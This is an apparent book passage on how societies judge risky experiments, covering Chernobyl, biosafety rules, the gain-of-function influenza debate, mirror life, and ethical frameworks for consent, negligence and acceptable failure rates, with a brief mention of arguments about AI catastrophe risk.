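The staff at Chernobyl were carrying out a safety test on the night of 26 April 1986. If the plant lost outside power, the diesel generators would take about a minute to supply the cooling pumps. The engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the pumps until then as it slowed down. Earlier attempts had failed for electrical reasons. The staff regarded the test as an electrical matter, so no one thoroughly reviewed how it would affect the reactor.

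A request from the electricity grid's controllers delayed the test by many hours, and a different shift took over. The reactor's power then dropped almost to nothing. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts of heat, well short of the planned 700, and they had to pull out nearly all the control rods to do it. They went ahead with the test anyway. The reactor was now in a dangerous state, because any extra steam in the cooling channels would speed up the reaction and so produce more steam.

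When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods with graphite sections at their lower ends began to enter the core. The graphite pushed out neutron-absorbing water before the absorbing part of the rods arrived, so for a few seconds the shutdown system increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power surged, explosions tore the reactor open, and about thirty people died within months, most of them from radiation sickness. Many more later developed thyroid cancer.

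Fermi had also raised a reactor's power by withdrawing control rods. But he knew the reactor's state from measurements at every step, his rods slowed the reaction as soon as they entered, and delayed neutrons gave him minutes to act. The Chernobyl operators had lost all three protections without realising it, so a test they thought was contained exposed people to the full consequences of a failure.

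Milder events had revealed flaws in Chernobyl's reactor design before the 1986 disaster. Some of the same weaknesses appeared in a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad. In 1983, physicists starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, observed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. The designers informed other plants and proposed changes, but had not made them by the time of the disaster. International experts at first mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators, but in 1992 they shifted much of the blame to the design and the secrecy around it.

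After each disaster, the nuclear industry made changes that it could have made earlier. Within a year of Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to share reports of small incidents. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers changed the control rods in their remaining reactors of the same type. After Fukushima, plants in many countries bought portable pumps and generators and stored them away from likely floods. Engineers learned a good deal of what they now know about reactor safety from these three accidents, though nobody had planned to learn it this way.

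No nuclear weapon has yet detonated by accident, but Rowan warns in *A Perfect Record* that the risk can never be fully eliminated. Weapon designers may have been luckier than reactor designers, as Goldsboro suggests, but they also have an easier problem. A stored weapon only has to do nothing, so its designers can arrange for damage to leave it inert. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and a day later a large one still gives off roughly 15 megawatts. It needs continued cooling, which until recently required working pumps in most designs.

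## How does pathogen research decide which experiments may be run?

A pathogen that escapes a laboratory can multiply, and a single infected worker may be enough to start an epidemic. Biologists therefore try to choose safety measures before an experiment begins, based on the worst outcome they think plausible. If no measure seems good enough, they are supposed not to run the experiment. They have followed this norm, with lapses, for half a century. But they have rarely had good figures for the risk, and two published estimates for one kind of influenza research differ by a factor of millions.

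### Choosing the room before the experiment

Laboratories commonly work at one of four biosafety levels:

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strains that rarely make healthy adults ill | ordinary good practice |
| 2 | causes of disease that seldom spread through the air, such as salmonella | restricted access, protective clothing, cabinets for work that could create droplets |
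| 3 | causes of serious disease that people can catch by breathing, such as tuberculosis | air that flows only inwards, sealed surfaces, tighter control of entry |
| 4 | causes of often fatal disease with little or no treatment, such as Marburg virus | suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, in an isolated unit |

A laboratory can't qualify for a lower level by avoiding accidents. Staff who have handled tuberculosis for twenty years without an infection still work at level 3, because the level depends mainly on what the bacterium could do. Unlike the limits for nuclear warheads, the levels specify equipment and working practices but no permitted chance of failure. Biologists can therefore assign a level to a new microbe before anyone has accident figures for it, but they never have to state how safe the level is.

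The norm also includes prior review. American institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee, which checks the planned containment and must approve riskier experiments before they start. The committee has to foresee what an experiment might produce, but sometimes nobody does. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The staff were not at risk because mousepox does not infect people.

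The American rules have had a large gap. The current NIH guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, according to the agency's comparison of its current and proposed requirements (NIH, 2026). A draft policy described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease. NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November 2026.

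### Asilomar

The guidelines that the NIH now wants to replace grew out of an unfinished experiment. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to bacterial DNA. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and persuaded him to stop.

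Berg then chaired a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which in 1974 asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of gene-splicing. Many disagreed, but according to AI Impacts they complied. In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California, with 12 journalists watching. They agreed that most of the research could resume under strict rules, but that experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes should wait.

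The conference's central idea was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, as in the biosafety levels, and also biological, using bacteria so weakened that they would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A spill would then be dangerous only if both kinds of containment failed. In 1976, the NIH began requiring the researchers it funded to follow rules based on these recommendations.

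Berg said in 2015 that the 1974 committee had privately thought there was probably little or no danger, but that "nobody could say zero risk". In 2007 he had conceded that they overestimated the risks, but maintained that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach".

The later record supports both remarks. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists ran one of the feared experiments in a maximum-containment laboratory, using a virus that infects mice but not people. Bacteria carrying the virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the rules in stages as similar results and thousands of uneventful experiments accumulated.

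Biologists still used trial and error, but they started with more protection than they thought they needed, then used evidence from contained tests to decide how much to remove. The extra protection caused some delay and required some expensive laboratories, but they could accept and correct that mistake, while the harm from too little protection might have been permanent. Their good record covers only the experiments they allowed, and the safety of splicing ordinary genes into weakened bacteria tells us little about whether it is safe to make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

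### Influenza that spreads between mammals

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 bird flu virus was killing more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could look for those changes in wild viruses. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that both teams created viruses that spread more easily between mammals than natural H5N1 does. Experiments that give a microbe a new or stronger ability are known as gain-of-function research.

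A US government advisory board saw the results in 2011 and asked the teams to hold back publication, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In January 2012 the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They defended the work as safe and important, but wanted time for a public debate. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and the researchers ended it themselves after judging that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Both papers appeared in 2012.

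In 1974, biologists held off on the experiments that worried them. By the time the advisory board debated whether to publish the bird flu research in 2012, the viruses had already been made. The next year, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar research on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) pointed out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

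Supporters of the research argued that wild H5N1 was mutating anyway and that knowing the warning signs in advance was better. Critics accepted that the knowledge might be useful but asked whether researchers could get it more safely. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules for experiments on people. They argued that a risk to human life is justified only if the benefits outweigh it and safer methods cannot provide them. Researchers could, for instance, study single viral proteins that cannot infect anyone, or compare natural strains. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that, on this view, only the extra benefit a dangerous experiment offers over the safer ones counts in its favour.

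### Two estimates, millions of times apart

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to quantify the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They imagined a level 3 laboratory working for one year with an influenza virus that spreads easily between people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby used official records of American level 3 laboratories to estimate the chance of a worker becoming infected. The records showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They used epidemic models to estimate a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start widespread transmission. Earlier influenza pandemics had infected roughly a third of the world, and a new one on that scale would have infected over two billion people. They considered death rates from 1% up to the 60%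 recorded for H5N1.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worker infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | about 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The expected deaths are the product of the two rows above them. Even the low figure is well above the 120 expected deaths that Kent thought nobody would accept for a particle collider. The risk also accumulates. If ten laboratories worked for ten years at these rates, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one infected worker and between a 1% and 11% chance of a pandemic.

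Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that such a pandemic should happen less than once in 33 billion years. That is about 3 chances in 100 billion per year, or 3 million to 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

Almost all of this gap comes from the first two rows of the table. Fouchier objected that the infections in the American records involved bacteria and fungi, not viruses, and came from many kinds of laboratories. The Rotterdam laboratory had more protection than level 3 requires, its staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone exposed to the virus would receive antiviral drugs and go into isolation. An infected worker was therefore much less likely to start an outbreak. It was also uncertain whether a virus that spread between ferrets would spread between people.

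These are good reasons to think that 0.2% was too high for Rotterdam, but they don't justify a figure like one in 33 billion years. By the rule of three, the laboratory would need a clean record of about 100 billion years to demonstrate it. The figure has to come from multiplying the effects of many safeguards, so it depends on the safeguards failing independently. Redundant software and backup generators had the same weakness. If there is just one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning is badly wrong, and the true risk is then Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of one in 10,000 per year, that possibility alone contributes a risk of one in ten million per year. This is about 3,000 times Fouchier's total.

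Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain. It rests on only four infections, so the true infection rate could be anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.5% a year, even if every laboratory had the same risk. Using a second set of records, from the NIH's infectious disease institute, they calculated a higher estimate, a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per year for each full-time worker. They also had to assume that the altered virus would behave in people like a fully adapted pandemic strain. Their range is more believable than Fouchier's figure mainly because it is wide and based more closely on actual accidents.

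In 2014 the NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to produce a long study of the experiments' risks and benefits. The firm mostly compared the experiments with one another and with work on natural strains, because it had too little information about accidents to calculate absolute risks with any confidence.

### What the accident records contain

In the spring of 2004, two researchers at an institute in Beijing separately caught SARS, a coronavirus disease that health workers had stopped from spreading the year before. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. Nine people caught the disease before quarantine ended the outbreak. Investigators suspected that staff had handled virus they wrongly believed was dead.

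This kind of infection happens only when workers are mistaken about what they are handling, and extra equipment helps only if they know they need it. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent poultry researchers a sample of mild bird flu that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated with H5N1. The mistake was discovered after the researchers' chickens died.

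Other exposures have had no visible consequences. In 2004 and 2005, thousands of laboratories received test kits containing H2N2, the influenza virus that caused the 1957 pandemic. It had stopped circulating in 1968, so most people born later had no immunity. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* reports that tests on a small number of German workers showed no evidence of infection. The results suggest that the risk was low under controlled conditions, but the paper describes the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown.

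A review of American reports from 2004 to 2010 found 11 laboratory infections with the most closely regulated microbes and toxins, none of which spread to another person. With so few cases, the chance of each infection spreading could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Most of those microbes also rarely pass between people, so the record provides little guidance about influenza.

In the most serious case on record, an H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and then spread around the world, though this may not have been a laboratory accident. Unusually, it mainly affected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to very similar H1N1 strains, which circulated until 1957. Genetic tests showed that the new virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. It had almost certainly been kept in a freezer for most of the intervening 27 years,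 because influenza changes constantly as it passes from person to person and should have looked quite different if it had been spreading unseen.

How the 1977 H1N1 strain got out is less certain. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) and thought a vaccine trial was a more likely source than a laboratory leak. Several countries were working on H1N1 vaccines at the time, and a leading Chinese virologist later told an American colleague that the outbreak had come from trials in which several thousand military recruits received live virus. Nobody has published records that would confirm this. The 1977 pandemic therefore shows that research or vaccination can start a pandemic, but if Rozo and Gronvall are right, it should not be counted as a laboratory escape in estimates of the escape rate per laboratory-year.

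Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with research or with infected animals, and any estimate of how often research has caused pandemics depends on whether COVID-19 is counted.

Better reporting could improve estimates of how often laboratory workers become infected, but it would hardly improve estimates of how often an infection starts a pandemic. NIH-funded institutions must immediately report any known or possible exposure at biosafety levels 3 and 4 during the genetic research that the guidelines cover. The public can obtain these reports through freedom-of-information requests. The proposed rules would extend reporting to infections and releases involving ordinary disease-causing microbes.

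### Twelve years of American rules

In 2014, besides the H5N1 mix-up, dozens of CDC staff faced possible exposure to live anthrax. That July, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington, though by international agreement only two laboratories may hold the virus. In October the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while its advisers considered what to do.

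The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for certain proposals. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives the department's definition of a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The review covered experiments expected to enhance such a pathogen, but not viruses found in nature, however dangerous.

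In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) complained that the public could not see how reviewers reached their decisions. They wanted the government to publish each review before the experiment began, require approval from senior officials, and seek a common approach with other countries.

Another weakness is that prior review depends heavily on correct predictions, and the backup on researchers reporting their own unexpected results. For example, the NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, to study bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The NIH decided that the work did not need the special review, but told EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that mice given an altered virus had unexpectedly become sicker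 than mice given the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the NIH's account. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The viruses it studied were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

A broader policy, published in May 2024, never came into force. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. It also called for suspending federal funding for what it named "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days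 after the order, NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such work through its *Implementation Update*.

The replacement took more than fourteen months. Issued on 20 July 2026, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for any experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven results, and it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The seven results are:

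- more harmful effects
- weaker protection from immunity or vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or an ability to avoid detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in which hosts or tissues the microbe infects
- a host population that is more susceptible to it
- the recreation of an extinct or eradicated microbe

A single body outside the funding agencies reviews any experiment that might produce one of these results and recommends whether it may go ahead. Researchers who find that their work has produced such a result must stop immediately and notify the government within 24 hours. If they fail to report it, they and their institutions can lose federal funding for up to five years.

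This policy applies the norm more strictly than any earlier American policy, because it refuses to allow experiments in the prohibited class rather than requiring that they be contained. But it is hard to tell which experiments fall in that class. An experiment has "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no number. A footnote also asks people to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medicines and vaccines, without explaining how this fits with an outright ban. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the government's health preparedness agency, ASPR, nevertheless calls the policy "a single, clear standard".

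Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Why the New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). Gronvall sees them as an attempt to scare people away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

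Huxiu reports that forty projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable. The tuberculosis projects support the critics' case, because a release could kill people but would hardly be the kind of irreversible global disaster that makes learning from accidents unacceptable. The policy's definition of serious consequences even includes losses of trade. The policy therefore applies its strictest remedy to many experiments whose failures people could contain and learn from.

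The policy also doesn't cover some of the most dangerous possibilities. Regulating privately funded work would require new legislation, although institutions that take federal money must report any such work they host. The policy has no authority over laboratories abroad that other governments or companies fund. Researchers first decide whether their own projects are risky, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe.

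The government gave itself 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay paused until both were in place. In mid-November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still told them to watch for the guidance.

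### An organism nobody has built

Influenza researchers argue about experiments that someone has already done, whereas biologists are trying to reach a decision about mirror life while it is still impossible to make.

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

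In December 2024, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Adamala and 37 other scientists called for nobody to build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary life. They argued that immune systems depend heavily on recognising and cutting up molecules of the usual handedness, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but the scientists thought it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. If it established itself in soil or water, nobody would know how to remove it.

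They thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and proposed that scientists and funders rule out making one unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not trust containment to make an exception safe, even if engineers designed the bacterium to die outside the laboratory, because such safeguards can fail through mutation or human error, and people could remove them on purpose.

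No one has ever found a mirror organism, so biologists can't draw on observations of nature as the collider physicists did. They can still test parts of the argument without making one, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins or checking whether ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. Experiments with mirror proteins have generally found weaker immune responses, which supports the warning. But these experiments can't show how a complete mirror bacterium would fare inside an animal or in a field, and testing that directly would require creating one.

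The case for refusing to allow the creation of mirror bacteria is unusually strong because little would be lost. Adamala and colleagues could name few benefits of a whole mirror bacterium that mirror molecules could not provide, so their proposal passes the test that Lipsitch and Galvani applied to influenza. More would be lost if the ban extended to the molecules and the machinery for making them. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remain a very distant prospect and that fear of them should not halt useful work on mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues also wanted most of that work to continue. The harder disagreement is over parts such as a mirror ribosome, the apparatus that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs cheaper, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a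 mirror cell.

By September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu, and scientists were divided over a ban. The American policy of July 2026 does withhold federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms," which a footnote lists among the prohibited results. It does not mention mirror ribosomes.

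## When is it irresponsible to run an unsafe experiment?

Scientists have an unusual freedom to be wrong. A physicist whose theory fails a test has usually done nothing blameworthy, while an engineer whose bridge collapses may end up in court. In *Society as a laboratory*, Krohn and Weyer (1994) trace this freedom to royal privileges of the 17th century and argue that it depends on two conditions. Laboratory experiments must have practically no effect outside the laboratory, because scientists can reverse them, interrupt them or keep them too small to matter. Scientific theories must also have practically no effect on everyday life, so that scientists can withdraw a theory that fails.

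A full-exposure trial, by definition, fails the condition about the laboratory. A mistake would harm other people, so the experimenter can no longer claim the scientist's excuse. The trial may still be justified, but the experimenter has to answer the same complaints as anyone else who puts others in danger.

### Society as a laboratory

According to Krohn and Weyer, much research happens outside laboratories without anyone calling it research. Companies and governments describe a new technology as an application of proven knowledge, then learn things from its use that they could not have learned otherwise.

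Krohn and Weyer give dioxin as one example. Around 1950, workers making herbicides at the Boehringer company in Hamburg developed a severe skin disease, and a scientist traced it to dioxin, an unwanted by-product. Boehringer changed its process and in 1957 warned the other manufacturers. At the American company Dow, staff filed the letter and forgot it. Production by the old method grew, and from 1961 the United States sprayed the herbicides over Vietnam for about a decade. When Dow later faced lawsuits, its critics charged that it had never researched the effects of long-term exposure, but Krohn and Weyer replied that the exposure itself had served as that research.

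On one definition, a social change is an experiment only if somebody has hypotheses, a situation that tests them, and an organised way of observing the results. Some cases plainly qualify. For example, between 1963 and 1965, scientists funded by the US Atomic Energy Commission studied how radioactive iodine passed from the air to grass, cows and milk at a test site in Idaho, and people drank the milk.

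Reactor safety is a harder case because engineers use theories of accidents to prevent the events that would test those theories. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for leaks and started a serious fire in the cable insulation. The 1974 version of Rasmussen's reactor study did not cover such a fire. When engineers then simulated the effects on electrical safety systems, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors.

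Some knowledge comes only from use, and Krohn and Weyer thought that societies would increasingly have to negotiate the conditions for experimenting in this way. They didn't conclude that people should stop, but they left open what the conditions should be.

### Consent

The most obvious objection to an unsafe experiment is that nobody asked the people at risk for their consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, first requires the voluntary consent of every subject. It also lets subjects leave and forbids experiments that doctors have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the doctors are also subjects. When Lipsitch and Galvani applied the Code to influenza research, they relied on its rules about benefits and safer alternatives, not its rule about consent.

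*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains that it is hard to get consent from everyone an experiment could harm. Experimenters often cannot identify all of these people. If they could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. Even if only one in a million refused, that would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. With a new technology, the facts a sensible person would want before agreeing may not be known yet. And if the experiment risks extinction, most of the people with something to lose cannot consent because they have not been born.

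In their work on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested that a group of representatives could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel objects that they did not say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member could still veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, the outvoted minority has not consented. He would replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, plus protections for the minority.

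A rule that everyone at risk must consent would condemn the Brookhaven collider and probably every power station, so it cannot separate reckless experiments from ordinary ones. A more useful rule would require approval from someone entitled to speak for the people at risk. The Trinity test met this requirement only weakly, because a wartime government approved it in secret and people in other countries, who shared the same atmosphere, had no say.

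### Negligence

A second complaint is carelessness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept an attendant on board. He compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P), and the loss if the accident happened (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

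B < P × L

Suppose a $10 million valve would prevent an accident that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss, P × L, is $100 million, so the owner should buy the valve. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the owner may reasonably do without it.

The formula is useful only with a believable value for P, and two estimates for influenza research are so far apart that they would hardly help a judge. Suppose that preventing one death is worth $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators assume. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate was 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, based on a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. That would justify spending $20 billion on precautions. Fouchier's odds for a pandemic of the same size would justify spending about $6,000.

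Very large values of L cause a different problem. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody justifies $80 million in precautions, a plausible sum for a large collider. But if L includes the 10^17 future lives that Kent considered, the same chance justifies a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. If L has no limit, any chance above zero justifies unlimited spending, so the formula gives the same answer for a one-in-a-thousand risk as for a one-in-a-trillion risk.

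Negligence law also works mainly by making people pay after they cause harm. A company worth $10 billion loses no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $10 billion one, because it can pay only what it has. After a terminal failure, nobody would be left to sue or pay. For these risks, the comparison has to come before the experiment, when P is least certain.

### The cost of being wrong

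The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty as everybody else to consider what will happen if they are wrong, and that nobody should excuse them from it. Emergency doctors, for example, treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, builds on Douglas's argument and says that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

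A short calculation shows how this shifts the burden of proof. Let p be the chance that an experiment is disastrous, D the cost of running it if it is, and G what people lose by cancelling it if it is harmless. Going ahead is better on average only if

p × D < (1 − p) × G

When p is small, it must therefore be below about G/D. If the disaster would be a million times worse than a needless cancellation, the experimenters need to be about 99.9999% sure that the experiment is safe. People who want to stop it only need to give good reason to put the chance of disaster above one in a million.

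Price used this reasoning against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. He argued that the editors could not have been sure enough that AI wouldn't be catastrophic to dismiss the warnings of leading researchers, though he didn't claim to know that it would be.

Price also proposed the accident rate of airline flights as "a very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk from AI, which might threaten the whole species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per ten million flights. With eight billion people at risk, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone means 800 expected deaths, far more than Kent would have tolerated. It is also unclear whether one flight would correspond to a new model, a year of development, or the whole history of AI.

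The low bar for taking a danger seriously has a drawback, because people can always describe another disaster, as Häfele found with reactors. Price advises listening to those with relevant training or experience, but this helps less when they disagree. Once people take a danger seriously under his principle, they still have to decide how much to give up to avoid it, since G may be large too.

### Judging one's own case

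On 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, warned that the next morning would be too cold for the rockets' rubber seals. Their managers at first recommended delaying the launch. After NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", the managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board.

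Price writes that NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. If the failure rate had been one in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Krohn and Weyer note that NASA flew people before it had confirmed the shuttle's reliability, partly to save on expensive tests. The first crews had ejector seats, which NASA later removed.

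The managers had a schedule to keep, which probably affected what they were willing to believe. But people with a stake in the outcome can still be right. The Thiokol engineers also worked for the company, and the people who understand a new technology best usually have careers in it. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider had an obvious stake in physics, which is why Kent wanted more disinterested reviewers, yet their theoretical case was strong. A conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check the argument, but it isn't evidence that the experiment is dangerous.

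### Sixteen conditions

Van de Poel tried to turn the ethics of medical experiments into conditions for introducing new technologies. He compared the Nuremberg Code with two later sets of rules, related their articles to four principles of medical ethics, and rewrote them for cases in which the harms may be unknown and fall on whole communities:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | no other reasonable way to learn about the risks; monitoring; ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment; containment as far as reasonably possible; gradual scaling up; flexibility, without becoming locked in; no loss of resilience |
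| Do good | a reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibilities |
| Respect autonomy | people know about the experiment; democratically legitimate bodies approve it; those exposed can influence it; they can withdraw |
| Be fair | protection or special benefits for vulnerable people; a fair distribution of dangers and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

Fermi's first reactor experiment proceeded in small, measured steps and would have met most of the conditions for avoiding harm, but it would have failed nearly all the conditions about autonomy, because not even the university's president had been asked.

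A trial that exposes everyone to a possible unrecoverable failure can't meet several of the conditions for a responsible experiment, however careful the experimenters are. People can't withdraw from it, and those it kills can't be compensated. Scaling up gradually helps only if the danger also grows gradually or at least gives some warning.

Reversing a technology requires more than being able to shut it down. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, distinguishes between being able to stop a technology from spreading and being able to undo what it has already done. A country that closes its reactors will still have radioactive waste for thousands of years. Closing them may also be difficult because so much has come to depend on their electricity. Van de Poel describes this difficulty using David Collingridge's "control dilemma": while a technology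 is new enough to change easily, people don't know its effects, and once they know them, it may be too entrenched to change.

Van de Poel left out two of the stricter medical rules. He omitted the ban on experiments that might kill because nobody introducing a new technology can promise to avoid all harm, and the requirement that benefits exceed risks because people often know too little about either to compare them. Both omissions are sensible for something like a new sunscreen but too permissive for a technology that could fail catastrophically, since almost any technology has some expected benefit. He regards his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a society would still have to decide which ones it will never waive.

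### Three different accusations

People who call an experiment irresponsible may be making any of three claims, and the same answer won't satisfy all of them:

| Objection | Claim | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| absolute | the experiment is wrong whatever the odds | consent, or a reason why it is unnecessary |
| threshold | the risk is above the tolerable failure rate | a safer design or a better estimate |
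| procedural | nobody has yet made the case for safety and had it independently reviewed | the case and the review |

The threshold objection to the Trinity test fails if Bethe was right that the air could not ignite, because the danger of ignition was then below any threshold. The procedural objection still applies, because the people who checked the calculations worked on the bomb, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not write their report until a year after the test. The absolute objection also still applies, and no calculation could have answered it. Both objections concern what the physicists owed other people before the test, so they hold even though the atmosphere didn't burn.

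The procedural objection is the easiest to act on, because outsiders can see whether a review has happened even when they cannot judge the physics, and nobody has to prove that the experiment is dangerous. But reviewers must eventually approve or reject the experiment, and unless they have some idea of how much risk is too much, the review may only delay the argument.

### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

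In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. He thought that such demands often make people less safe. People learn what is harmful largely by trying things, so the rule blocks the main way to get the knowledge that a guarantee would require.

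Wildavsky also pointed out that the world is already dangerous, so a new drug or machine that harms some people may also replace something worse. When officials approve a harmful drug, its victims can be identified and can sue, but people who die because officials blocked a useful drug never find out that it could have saved them. He thought that a technology's good and bad effects usually come together, so a society can't accept only the good ones. He also thought that growing wealth had improved people's health more than most safety rules had.

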